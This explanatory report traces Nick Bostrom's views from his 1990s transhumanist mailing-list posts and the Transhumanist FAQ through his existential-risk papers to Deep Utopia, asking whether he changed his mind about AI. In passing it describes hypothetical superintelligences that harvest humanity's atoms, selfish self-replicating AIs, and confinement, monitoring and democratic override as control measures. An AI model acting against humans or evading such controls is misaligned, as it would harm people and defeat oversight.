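# Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia: change of mind or return to earlier transhumanist optimism?

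## The claim that Bostrom changed his mind

Nick Bostrom (born 1973) is a Swedish philosopher best known for two books about the arrival of machines far more intelligent than people. *Superintelligence* (2014) is about how that event could destroy humanity. *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people would do with their lives if it went well and machines did everything better. Parts of the press and several reviewers took the later book and the interviews around it as evidence that Bostrom had gone from fearing AI to welcoming it. His earlier career makes that reading less certain, because he was a transhumanist long before he became famous for his warnings.

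Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome ageing and the limits of human mind and body. Bostrom's essay *Transhumanist Values* traces it to secular humanism, which relied on education and cultural refinement to improve people. Transhumanism adds "direct application of medicine and technology". Someone enhanced until their basic capacities far exceeded those of any present human would be a posthuman.

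Bostrom came to transhumanism as a student. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, describes him collecting degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience and spending his remaining time emailing and meeting other transhumanists. In the 1990s he joined the Extropians, an online transhumanist community whose members thought living beings should be able to defy entropy, the tendency of things to decay. In 1998, while a doctoral student in London, he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), now called Humanity+. When Hughes (2000) interviewed him for American radio in *World Transhumanism (2000-09-22)*, he was doing research at Yale and was still publicly a transhumanist organiser.

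In 2005 the technology entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford University more than £70 million. A small part of it paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, initially for a few people for three years. By Ough's account, the institute began mainly with the ethics of human enhancement, though its staff were also writing about catastrophes, and Bostrom co-edited a book on them in 2008. In the early 2010s, as machine learning improved, the enhancement work largely stopped. Bostrom was writing a book on catastrophic risks, and its chapter on AI grew into the whole book, *Superintelligence*. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Bostrom directed the institute until it closed in April 2024, within weeks of the publication of *Deep Utopia*. His website now lists him as founder and director of research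 of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

The concept of existential risk links Bostrom's transhumanism to his warnings. An existential risk is a threat that would end intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically cut its potential. People tend to remember the first half of that definition. Under the second half, a civilisation that survived for a million years but never got beyond roughly present technology could also count as an existential catastrophe. Only someone who already thought there was an enormous amount to lose would call it one, so the concept most closely tied to Bostrom's reputation for gloom depends on a very high estimate of how good the future could be.

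### How the story spread

Claims that Bostrom had changed his mind began some months before *Deep Utopia*. In an interview with the website UnHerd in late 2023, he said that concern about AI was still slightly too low but might overshoot, so that the world never built it at all. A commentator named Jordan Chase-Young posted a transcript with the announcement that Bostrom "regrets focusing on AI risk". The economist Tyler Cowen linked to it with the words "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist". The investor Peter Thiel had several times called Bostrom the Antichrist. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* described an "about-face" and likened Bostrom to Oppenheimer. The article is undated but includes a post of 11 November 2023 in which Louis Anslow described Bostrom as "admitting that AI panic feels out of control".

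The same article contains evidence against its headline. It criticizes Bostrom for still thinking permanent stagnation less likely than an AI turning against humanity, a ranking he would presumably have revised if he had changed his mind.

In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found that about the first 80 per cent of the interview was about existential risk. He summarised the disputed remainder as four claims: never building artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) would be a tragedy; there is now a small chance that it will never be built; AGI could help against other existential risks, such as engineered diseases; and Bostrom regretted having concentrated on the dangers. Mowshowitz thought only the regret was unusual among people who worry about AI, and it confused him because Bostrom asked for more concern in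 the same interview.

As evidence that the rest was common ground, Mowshowitz quoted Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the most pessimistic organisations in the field. Bensinger had written in June 2022 that the institute's leaders thought never building AGI "would be the worst catastrophe in history". This suggests that a person can say such a thing and still be worried about AI. Bensinger's disagreement with Bostrom was about likelihoods, because Bensinger thought the world far more likely to react too little than too much.

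In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Mowshowitz does concede a substantial shift in emphasis since an old question-and-answer session in which Bostrom, asked whether we should build an AI, replied "not any time soon". That shift is about timing, and it is better evidence for a change of mind than anything in the headlines.

People could then point to *Deep Utopia* as a sign that Bostrom had changed his mind. Bostrom himself contrasted it with *Superintelligence*. On the book's web page, Bostrom (2024) says *Superintelligence* was about what might happen if AI development goes wrong, then asks, "But what if things go right?" Reviewers took up the contrast. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that Bostrom got famous by asking what happens if technology is really bad, and that the new book "breaks from his usual oeuvre" by asking what happens if it is really good. Smith, in *Nick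 Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, contrasted the two books in much the same way.

This is a fair description of the two books' subjects, but it is shakier as a description of Bostrom's output, and Alexander's own review contains a small piece of evidence against it. *Deep Utopia* imagines a "solved world" in which technology is mature, society is well governed and human effort is no longer needed. To convey how good the bliss of that world would feel, Alexander quotes a sentence about tears of gratitude that would make rivers overflow. The sentence comes from *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008), a short piece in which a possible future self writes back to a present-day human. Its first version dates from about 2006, so Bostrom's earlier work already included some writing about utopia.

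Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (April 2024) offers an explanation that doesn't require Bostrom to have changed his mind. It says he was describing his hopes "presumably to limit the risk" that fear of AI would lead to something like the Butlerian Jihad, the crusade against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. On this view, his audience had changed. In 2014 hardly anyone outside a few small institutes worried about superintelligence, but by 2024 governments were holding summits on it, so a writer with the same opinions might well decide to emphasize his hopes instead of his fears. As "presumably" indicates, the reviewer is guessing at Bostrom's motive.

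The claim that Bostrom had changed his mind did not last long in the press either. In September 2025, Al-Sibai (2025) published *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, which repeated a 2019 remark that AI was a bigger threat to human existence than climate change. It seems likelier that reporters were choosing different parts of a mixed view than that Bostrom reversed his position twice in two years.

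### What "optimism" runs together

Much of the confusion comes from the word "optimist", which can describe someone's answer to any of three separate questions: how good the best future could be, how likely disaster is, and how fast to proceed.

A person can be very hopeful about a destination and afraid of the journey there without contradiction. In an invented case, a hundred people live on an island where the soil is failing. One of them, Ines, has seen the mainland and is certain that life there would be better than anything the islanders have known. She also thinks that their only ship has a 40 per cent chance of sinking with everyone aboard, so she fears the crossing.

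Those two beliefs also don't tell her when to sail. Suppose that a year's work on the hull would cut the chance of sinking to 35 per cent, a second year's work would cut it to 34, and two islanders die of old age every year. On average, 60 people get across if they sail now (100 × 0.60), 63.7 if they wait a year (98 × 0.65), and 63.4 if they wait two years (96 × 0.66), so it is worth repairing the hull for one year but not for a second.

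That sum counts only the people now on the island, so it reflects a person-affecting view. On such a view, what matters is what happens to people who already exist, and it is no loss if others never come to exist. An impersonal view also counts the good lives that future people could have, which makes extinction an immense loss. Suppose a safe landing would lead to 100,000 descendants over the centuries. The second year of repairs, which lowers the chance of sinking by one percentage point, is now worth 1,000 lives on average, against two islanders who die waiting. On this view, Ines should stay and keep working on the hull, even for a third year that gains only a hundredth of a point, because that is still worth ten lives on average.

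She had the same picture of the mainland and the same fear of the ship in both calculations. The sailing date changed because she changed whom she counted. Similarly, Bostrom's advice about speed could change because he changed whose interests he counts, even if his hopes and his estimate of the danger stayed the same.

An impersonal view also gives some reason to hurry. Ough quotes an estimate Bostrom used in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that every century of delay in settling space loses at least 10⁴⁶ potential human lives in our part of the universe. Bostrom said the figure was speculative, and it makes any delay look terrible. But extinction would lose the lives of all future centuries, so someone who takes the figure seriously should accept a long delay in exchange for a small gain in safety.

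Bostrom kept the three questions separate at about the same time. In the abstract of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he calls superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, "the most important invention ever made". He warns that it might become unstoppable, so giving it motives friendly to humans is crucial. He then considers the costs and benefits of speeding up or slowing down its development as a further question.

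### Conversion, return and continuity

Headlines say that Bostrom feared advanced AI and later came to hope for it. If that is right, he should have written little about utopia before 2024. *Letter from Utopia* counts against this reading, although one short letter could be an exception, so it matters how much else he wrote. A narrower version of the claim is harder to dismiss. Bostrom might always have thought the best future would be wonderful and changed his mind only about the odds or the pace. Old utopian essays, however many there are, would not be evidence against that.

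The return hypothesis is that Bostrom was hopeful in the 1990s, became gloomier, and then went back to his earlier views. No named writer seems to have argued for this at any length, so this report treats it as a hypothesis. Ginevra Davis comes closest to arguing for it, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*. The headline suggests a conversion, but Davis calls Bostrom "techno-optimistic by disposition" and points out that before his warnings about AI he had argued for abolishing biological ageing and had counted the lives lost to each second of delay in colonising space. Davis remarks in passing that *Deep Utopia* appears to be his "attempt to get back to what matters", but does not test the idea.

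Bostrom's career gives some support to the idea that *Deep Utopia* is a return to his earlier optimism, since his institute moved from studying enhancement to studying catastrophe. At least one commentator also felt that he had drifted from transhumanism. An essay on the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation, an organisation concerned with technological dangers, calls his idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit", because he treats risk as a threat when a transhumanist ought to see opportunities in it. Bostrom had a different view of how transhumanists should regard risk. In *Transhumanist Values* he wrote that the risks "must be taken very seriously" and that thoughtful transhumanists knew this.

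Bostrom may also have turned to catastrophe because few others were working on it. Ough quotes Anders Sandberg, a fellow Extropian and one of Bostrom's first hires, on how the institute worked: it found a neglected topic, showed that progress was possible, drew in good people and moved on to the next topic. AI risk was extremely neglected in 2010. Bostrom could have spent ten years on it for that reason without becoming less hopeful about the future beyond the danger. If *Deep Utopia* is a return to optimism, his hope must have faded in between. The date on *Letter from Utopia* is a problem for that view too, because Bostrom was still revising the letter in 2020, well into the period when he would have to have been less hopeful.

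On the continuity view, Bostrom's hopes and fears were both present throughout, so both should appear in every period. There is some early evidence for this. By 2001, three years after co-founding the WTA, he was writing that nanotechnology and machine intelligence might cut off the ascent to a transhuman future. But continuity is too easy to satisfy if any mention of hope and fear counts, because almost any utopian essay has a cautious paragraph and almost any book of warnings ends on a hopeful page. A more meaningful test is whether both matter to his arguments in each period, so that removing either would change his conclusions. Continuity could also hold for his views of the best future and the danger but fail for his view on speed, where it would have to account for the answer "not any time soon".

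## The 1990s to 2003: the Extropian mailing list and the Transhumanist FAQ

The Extropians grew up around the magazine *Extropy*, which Max More and Tom Morrow first published in 1988. They founded the Extropy Institute four years later. More had moved to California from Britain and changed his surname from O'Connor to remind himself always to improve. He wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. The principles of extropianism, his own version of transhumanism, included "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order". More later replaced "spontaneous order", which had a libertarian flavour, with "open society".

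In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) thinks the institute's mailing list may have mattered more than its conferences. Many people first came across transhumanism on the list in the mid-1990s. He says the quality of the posts varied, "putting it mildly", but the best were well ahead of anything in books or journals. The regulars included the economist Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden.

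When Bostrom and Pearce founded the WTA in early 1998, they wanted an organisation for transhumanists of all political views. They also wanted it to be academically respectable and to avoid the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier groups. In the association's founding Declaration, the members call it tragic if technophobia and needless bans deprive people of the benefits of technology, and equally tragic if a disaster or war involving advanced technology wipes out intelligent life. However, Bostrom's history reprints a text dated 2002, so the members may have given the two concerns equal weight only after the founding.

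### Drafts from the summer of 1998

The association's other founding document was the Transhumanist FAQ, which Bostrom drafted in public. In the summer of 1998 he posted batches of questions to the Extropian list, some with suggested answers, and asked subscribers for the rest. Bostrom's *FAQ: General questions* (1998), posted on 14 July, includes a draft definition of transhumanism and describes what might follow from superhuman AI and molecular nanotechnology (the hypothetical manufacture of almost anything, atom by atom). People might have lifelong happiness and "exhilarating peak experiences every day", and ageing and disease might disappear. Bostrom then adds, "Or by contrast, it could mean that intelligent life will go extinct."

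The July post shows that Bostrom was already pairing bliss with extinction in 1998. The better-known version is in his essay *What is Transhumanism?* (1998), where the possible futures range "from unlimited bliss to the extinction of intelligent life", but he "slightly revised" the essay in 2001 and may have added the phrase then. Another line in the essay, "The risks are as enormous as the potential benefits", may come from either year. The essay's example of the danger is nanotechnology in the hands of terrorists, and its entry on superintelligent machines mentions no danger.

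By his own account, Bostrom became more cautious between 1998 and 2001. In the essay's postscript, which is certainly from September 2001, he lists the main changes in his thinking over those three years. He had moved on from making people aware of the possibilities to "taking more account of the obstacles and downsides", and he now called planning against destructive uses of technology a central concern.

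Several of the 1998 drafts do read like the work of someone less cautious. Another subscriber, Michael Nielsen, suggested that the FAQ should have a question about dangers. In a post of 16 July 1998, Bostrom said he was too tired to propose answers to the latest batch of questions, and he left the last one, "Might transhuman technologies be dangerous?", unanswered. One subscriber replied "Only in the hands of dangerous people" in *Re: FAQ: Transhumanism and Nature*.

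In his post of 25 July 1998, Bostrom also left blank the answer to whether war with the new technologies might cause human extinction. He came closer to an answer further down, where he wrote that the really tricky part would be political. He said nobody knew whether the world's leaders could agree to prevent military uses of these technologies, or at least delay them until defences existed, and that human survival might depend on it. He was more optimistic about living alongside posthumans and superintelligent machines, because humans live peacefully with their dogs and cats, although he admitted that farm animals suggest "a much less appealing analogy".

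The clearest sign of a lighter mood is in Bostrom's *FAQ: Practicalities and the transhumanist program* (14 August 1998). To the question "What if it doesn't work?" he replied that we would presumably be back to the status quo, which would be disappointing, though we would have picked up some useful drugs and faster computers on the way. He did not mention extinction, although he had written a month earlier that it was possible. In the 2003 version of the answer, he added that there are ways to fail completely, through an existential disaster, and that preventing one is a top priority.

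### Controlling a superintelligence

Bostrom was more worried in his drafts on AI. In *FAQ: superintelligence*, posted on 4 August 1998, he called superintelligence "the last invention that humans will ever need to make", because superintelligences could do all further research better than people. By 2003 he had softened this to "may be the last invention". The big question, he wrote, was how to make it as likely as possible that superintelligences would benefit humans rather than harm them. He thought this might be the most important task humanity would ever face, and too broad for computer scientists to handle alone.

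That December he argued about it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known pessimists about AI but at the time held nearly the opposite view. Yudkowsky objected to building particular values into a superintelligence, and thought it would be immoral to make sure that such minds were kind to humans. In his reply of 7 December 1998, Bostrom proposed defining a moral system that put great value on human survival and on people's gradual change into posthumans, and then giving the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. He answered "Then possibly we're fucked" when Yudkowsky asked what would happen if we got it wrong.

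Yudkowsky compared the arrival of superintelligence to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. Bostrom took over the comparison and suggested that we latch on to the truck before it picked up speed and "try to get into the driver's seat". He hoped to spend the Christmas holiday writing a paper on how to control a superintelligence. This exchange passes the test for continuity better than any of the FAQ drafts because it shows both fear and hope. Bostrom wanted to control superintelligence because he feared what it might do otherwise, and he wanted to steer it rather than prevent it because he hoped for what it could bring.

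The posts that followed have the same double character. In *RE: Posthuman mind control* (1999), Bostrom debated a subscriber named Billy Brown, who thought that if posthumans came to reject our morality, it would be because our own values led there, and that we had no right to expect more. Bostrom replied that we did have a right to expect more if selection pressures produced selfish AIs that annihilated the human species and took its resources. The next day, in a second *Posthuman mind control* post (1999), he told Yudkowsky that many people would be foolish enough to build an AI that wanted to survive and reproduce, and that such a mind could evolve even if nobody built one.

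Brown also doubted that a rapidly self-improving AI would care about anything as mundane as its supply of atoms. In *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), Bostrom replied "Why not?" and argued that if the AI was even slightly better off with our atoms than without them, everyone could end up dead, unless we had been wise enough to make it ethical. The AI would not need to be malicious for this to happen, and the argument was still a standard reason for worrying about AI a quarter of a century later.

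But Bostrom was strikingly relaxed about how hard the problem would be. Yudkowsky had described a superintelligence with too rigid a definition of "human", which kept people alive for trillions of years and forbade them even to relieve their boredom. Bostrom thought the risk of such a blunder "pretty slim" and suggested a clause allowing humans to overrule the machine by democratic vote. In February 1999 he wrote that unintended consequences of this kind "can be easily avoided, it seems", if we gave the superintelligence a desire to interpret its values as its creators had meant them. For AIs of roughly human level, he thought confinement or close monitoring should be enough. He didn't estimate the danger numerically in any of these posts, but "easily" is much more optimistic than the tone of *Superintelligence*. The remark is the best evidence in the early record that he later became more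 pessimistic about the odds, which must be true if *Deep Utopia* is a return to his earlier optimism.

Bostrom still worried more than many of his fellow transhumanists. In August 1999 Sandberg suggested on the list that transhumanists publish more studies of the pros and cons of their ideas, so that people would not think them naive technophiles. Bostrom, in *Present dangers to transhumanism* (1999), thought this was the wrong reason, and that they should do it because the dangers were real. If transhumanists worried only about how to spread their ideas, he wrote, they were not serious about "what ought to be one half of transhumanism: anticipating and averting threats". He proposed thinking of transhumanism as favouring certain options that technology would offer, such as longer life, rather than as pro-technology. As a first step he would separate true threats, such as destructive nanotechnology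 and malicious AI, from small or imaginary ones, such as cloning and genetically modified food.

Bostrom's "ought to be" is a complaint, which implies that in 1999 the movement was not giving half its attention to threats. He was asking for more attention to them on the transhumanists' own mailing list while he ran the WTA, so it is hard to see his fear as something he acquired after leaving transhumanism.

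### The FAQ on danger and speed

On 20 February 1999, Bostrom announced the first version of the Transhumanist FAQ (*The FAQ is completed!*, 1999). It had more than 15,000 words and at least 50 contributors. He told the list that some objections to transhumanism pointed to real problems, and that the right response was to absorb them rather than evade them with clever rhetoric.

Bostrom's *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003), version 2.1, is a thorough revision of that text. By then close to a hundred people had contributed, and Yudkowsky had helped edit the whole document. Bostrom meant it to express a consensus, so any one sentence may be a compromise. Its answer on extinction cites his own 2002 paper "Existential Risks", so it can't show whether his transhumanism or his worry about extinction came first; only the posts of 1998 and 1999 can. The 2003 text is better evidence of what Bostrom was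 prepared to sign as chair of an organisation that was trying to recruit people.

In the Transhumanist FAQ, Bostrom begins his answer to whether future technologies might cause our extinction with "Yes". He discusses nanotechnology, biological warfare, AI, nuclear war and "something unknown", then considers the total probability that an existential disaster will happen before people get the chance to become posthuman. He writes that putting it below 20 per cent "would be unduly optimistic", and that the best estimate may be considerably higher. The figure covers all causes and has no end date, so it isn't directly comparable with later estimates for AI alone.

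He says that a superintelligence merely indifferent to human welfare could cause our extinction. He also warns that the first superintelligence might serve only one person or a small group. Some people would survive that, but he still counts it as an existential risk because most of humanity would lose its chance of a posthuman future.

Bostrom put the risk at 20 per cent or more but did not call for a halt. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had called for one in *Wired* magazine in 2000, urging researchers to give up robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Bostrom's FAQ repeats several replies to Joy. A worldwide ban was unrealistic and would mean giving up enormous benefits. It might also increase the danger by delaying protective technologies and leaving those who obeyed it weaker than those who cheated.

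His alternative is differential technological development, which means trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive instead of speeding up or slowing down all of them. Researchers would push ahead with vaccines and diagnostics and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. For nanotechnology, they would try to have a defence against destructive self-copying machines in place before many countries could build them.

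Bostrom then calls superintelligence "especially worth promoting" because it could help with a broad range of other threats. If there is a choice, he wants it developed before advanced nanotechnology, since superintelligence could help make nanotechnology safe, but nanotechnology could not similarly help make superintelligence safe.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that superintelligence carries an 8 per cent risk of extinction whenever it arrives, and that nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk if it comes first but only 2 per cent if a superintelligence is there to help. The chance of surviving both is then about 83 per cent (0.90 × 0.92) if nanotechnology comes first and about 90 per cent (0.92 × 0.98) if superintelligence does. But if nobody is close to building advanced nanotechnology, there is much less reason to hurry superintelligence, because it would still carry its own 8 per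 cent risk and there would be one less danger for it to reduce. In 2003 Bostrom thought nanotechnology might be close. The FAQ gives the experts' common guess for the first assembler, a machine that could build almost any structure atom by atom, as about 2018, give or take a decade. Someone who held his view then and later stopped expecting assemblers could have become less keen on fast AI without any change of values.

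The support for superintelligence is also conditional. In a separate answer, on whether posthumans or superintelligent machines would threaten ordinary humans, Bostrom writes that a superintelligence should have friendliness to humans as its top goal. He adds that its builders should have to show convincingly, before switching it on, that doing so is less dangerous than anything else they could do.

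Elsewhere in the FAQ he sounds much more impatient. About 150,000 people die every day, so for life extension and the technologies behind it "a delay of a single week equals one million avoidable premature deaths". He concludes that at least some fields need to go at "maximal speed". This is a person-affecting argument, about people who are already alive. His rule of thumb in the answer on bans has a different basis. It says we should minimise existential risk, because getting the benefits of technology at all matters more than getting them in their best form.

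Bostrom doesn't work out what to do when a delay would save the future but lead to more deaths in the present. A rough calculation suggests that this conflict was milder than it looks. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people would die during a year's delay, or 0.9 per cent of the 6.3 billion then living. Even someone who cared only about those 6.3 billion people should have accepted the delay if it cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, a twentieth of Bostrom's minimum estimate of that risk.

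### Boredom in a perfect world

The last of the FAQ's big objections, "Won't it be boring to live forever in a perfect world?", is the closest to *Deep Utopia*. Bostrom's reply begins, "Why not try it and see?" He says that nobody who stopped having to fill in tax returns would find life meaningless as a result. He does take one difficulty seriously. Some cognitive scientists think that each of us has a "set point" of happiness to which we return whatever happens. If they are right, a new car cheers us up only for a while, and the pleasure of living in a better world might fade in the same way.

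Bostrom's first remedy for boredom is more intelligence. Apes enjoy things that would bore us, but the intelligence that makes us bored by them also gave us art, science and mathematics. So if someone in an indefinitely long life tires of the improved world, it may be time "to bump up your intelligence another increment". His second remedy is to treat the set point as a design flaw and fix it. He would keep some boredom, because it stops us from wasting time on monotonous things. But he thinks it inconsistent to imagine a world with superhuman AI and mature nanotechnology where people still cannot adjust the brain circuits that produce boredom. He had already written in his draft of 14 August 1998 that control over our mental states could replace boredom and suffering with "a sense of deep meaningfulness and excitement".

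This is a good answer to the worry that people in utopia would feel bored, but it does little to address the fear that they would feel wonderful and have nothing worth doing. Bostrom had been closer to that second worry in the 2001 postscript, where he feared a "utopia" in which "we have forgotten to include the things we care about most". His example was love. Technology might one day give you the feeling of being loved, but you may want one particular person to actually love you, and changing your set point won't provide that.

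Bostrom still lists the FAQ on his website, with the comment that it "feels like from another era". People don't usually say that about a position they have returned to, so the comment is evidence against a simple return, although he may have meant only the FAQ's recruiting tone and its talk of assemblers by 2018. By the time he wrote *Deep Utopia*, however, he was no longer satisfied with the FAQ's answer on boredom, which took up little more than a page in 2003. Much of the book is about what that answer leaves out.

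## 2001–2014: existential risk, "Letter from Utopia" and Superintelligence

In April 2001, Bostrom presented a paper about human extinction at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that promoted nanotechnology. The published version, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal and endurable risk, a thinning ozone layer is global and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Terminal harms include those that leave their victims alive but permanently cripple their potential.

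Bostrom divides existential disasters into four classes. In a bang, intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act. In a crunch, people survive but never become posthuman, perhaps because the technology proves too difficult or because a world government like the one in *Brave New World* permanently stops progress. In a shriek, posthumans arrive but realise only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. This might happen if a small group controlled the first superintelligence and imposed its own values on everybody. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses what made it worth having. For example, competition might eliminate play by favouring beings that spend no resources on it.

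Of Bostrom's four categories, only the bang makes sense without some picture of a good posthuman future, because he defines the other three by how far they fall short of one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a century of civilisation at our present level is worth 1 and a century of posthuman civilisation is worth 1,000. Extinction would then lose everything, and staying at our present level for ever would lose 99.9 per cent of what we could have had. Anyone who accepts numbers like these should regard the two outcomes as almost equally bad. Bostrom thinks technology creates the greatest existential risks, but he also says that without it we would have no chance of avoiding existential disaster, since a permanent failure to develop it is itself a crunch.

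In his "subjective opinion", it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, and the best estimate might be considerably higher. The FAQ's figure a year later was slightly lower, at 20 per cent, perhaps only because the FAQ was a consensus document. He was not unusually gloomy among the few people who had published on the subject. Bostrom (2009) notes that the philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30 per cent chance of not surviving the next five centuries, and that the astronomer Martin Rees thought our odds of surviving the twenty-first century were no better than even. AI was not yet Bostrom's main worry. He roughly ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among bangs, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone might switch off.

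Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Because he hoped for much more than present technology allows, a safe world that never got beyond it would not count as okay, so the rule excludes a permanent halt to technological development. He wanted superintelligence early because, as he also argued in the FAQ, it could help against other dangers. But he feared disaster enough to think that if a country refused to regulate machines that could be used to destroy the biosphere, other states might have to attack it pre-emptively.

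In the paper, Bostrom also raised a problem that he returned to in 2026, when he wrote about the best time to build superintelligence. If a good future has to include as many as possible of the people alive today, a smooth transition to posthuman life eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because almost everyone now living would have died before it. The world's 150,000 deaths a day would already be part of that disaster. Bostrom called this "a profound axiological problem", meaning a problem about what is valuable, and left it open.

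### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom returned to the problem the following year in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he calculates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He mentions an estimate that each century of delay loses 10⁴⁶ potential lives, but he thinks its assumptions are too generous and works out a lower figure. He assumes 10¹³ stars, each of which could power computers that perform 10⁴² operations a second. If simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at once (10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷). With lives of about a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. He then repeats the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star instead of simulated people, and still gets a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

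Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, because an existential disaster would prevent the good future that a delay only postpones. Reducing that risk therefore takes priority over developing technology as fast as possible, although the argument at first appears to favor speed.

That figure follows if a civilisation spread across the galaxies could last a billion years, a cautious assumption because galaxies last for billions. Waiting ten million years would then lose one per cent of that time, and so about one per cent of the value. Raising the chance of success from 75 per cent, the highest that Bostrom's 2002 estimate allowed, to 76 per cent would be worth a delay of about 13 million years, because 76 per cent of 987 million years is about the same as 75 per cent of 1,000 million. Even an increase of a hundredth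 of a percentage point would justify waiting more than 100,000 years.

The argument assumes that future lives will be worth living, that they count however distant they are, and that more good lives are better than fewer. Bostrom thinks these assumptions can be relaxed a good deal. Someone who values friendship, noble character and beauty as well as pleasure would reach the same conclusion, and so would someone who discounts the future a little. A person-affecting view departs further from these assumptions.

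He reaches a separate conclusion for that view. If nobody now alive will live to see the colonised universe, extinction would cut an average of about 40 years from each of some six billion lives. He considers this terrible but comparable to poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override every other goal. He then argues that it would be overconfident to put the chance of some present people surviving that long below about 1 per cent. Those who did survive might enjoy billions of years of life with greatly expanded minds. Someone who cares about present people therefore has strong reasons both to avoid extinction and to hurry, and has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first.

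Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years on the impersonal view, but about a year, at the death rates of the time, if only people already alive count.

### The dragon and the letter

Bostrom wrote his most exuberant defences of transhumanism in the same decade. In "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005), a dragon demands thousands of human lives every day. The people grow so used to this that they build railways to deliver the victims, and learned men explain that the dragon gives life its meaning. When engineers finally kill it with a missile, the king is distraught that they could have done so years earlier and saved millions. The dragon stands for ageing, and almost all the danger in the story comes from waiting. Sandberg (2024) says in his final report on Bostrom's institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that the fable inspired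 music, artworks and several animated films.

"Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" (2008) is more sober. Bostrom picks out three basic capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking, and feeling. He defines a posthuman as a being that has at least one of these to a degree no present human could reach without new technology. He argues that some posthuman lives would be extremely good, and that it could be very good for people like us to become posthuman. He leaves aside the separate question of whether the attempt would be too dangerous.

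"Letter from Utopia" is structured around the same three capacities. The future self who writes it asks the reader to remember their best moment and how quickly the "soot" of ordinary life settled on it, then says that this moment was only a hint of life in Utopia. To get there, humans must make three transformations, which Bostrom calls "Secure life", "Expand cognition" and "Elevate well-being" in the website's 2020 version.

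Securing life means overcoming the causes of early death, then ageing, and eventually moving minds to something more durable than a brain. The future self considers any death before the heat death of the universe premature if the life is good. Expanding cognition means gaining new kinds of appreciation as well as more intelligence. A world without music would be much poorer, and there may be other things like it that we lack the capacity to appreciate. Elevating well-being means changing the brain so that people suffer less and feel far more joy.

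The letter makes two appeals. The first, "I hope you will become me," addresses people already alive, who would gain by living long enough to reach Utopia. In the second, the future self writes on behalf of future children and artificial people, and asks us to help them come into existence. Only someone with an impersonal view has much reason to grant the second request for their sake.

The warnings in "Letter from Utopia" are mostly about the third transformation, well-being. Bostrom writes that every emotion has a function, so people who remove the wrong ones may harm themselves, and that "fools will build fools' paradises". He accordingly ends this passage with the refrain "be patient in your effort", whereas the passages on life and cognition end with "redouble your effort". Near the end, the future self fears more generally that the pursuit of Utopia will bring out the worst in people.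 Many moths have burned in pursuit of a brighter future, it warns, so the reader should approach the light with care and swerve at the smell of singed wings.

Bostrom revised the letter over at least fifteen years. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which he co-founded, posted a version dated 31 December 2005. Version 1.4 existed by November 2007, and the media scholar Andy Miah announced a reply to it in *Letter to Utopia* (Miah, 2007). The journal *Studies in Ethics, Law, and Technology* published the letter on 9 April 2008, with an abstract in which Bostrom asks of the good life, "just how good could it be?"

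Some of the revisions to "Letter from Utopia" bear on whether Bostrom was becoming less hopeful. In the 2005 version, the future self is "concerned that the pursuit of utopia could bring out the worst in you". In a version dated 2010, which the blog Qualia Computing reprinted, Bostrom (2010) replaced "concerned" with "I fear" and "could" with "will". That version also includes a line that is not in the 2005 one: "Guilt is our knowledge that we could have created Utopia sooner." By 2010 he had strengthened both the warning and the regret about delay, and he kept both in 2020.

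The line about guilt resembles the king's grief in the fable and is the letter's clearest comment on speed. It fits even the impersonal argument of *Astronomical Waste*, where delay is a real loss, though far smaller than extinction. Bostrom doesn't say in the letter how much risk would be worth taking to arrive earlier. The letter's warnings are also less essential than those in the risk papers, because the future self would still ask us for the same three transformations without them. The letter is therefore strong evidence that Bostrom was hopeful in 2010, but weaker evidence that he was afraid.

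### From enhancement to superintelligence

The Future of Humanity Institute did change direction. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was a European Union study of human enhancement. Sandberg says this work was coming to an end by 2010 because the academic debate had settled into fixed positions and enhancement seemed likely to matter less over the coming years than AI and other catastrophic risks. In 2011 and 2012 the institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety.

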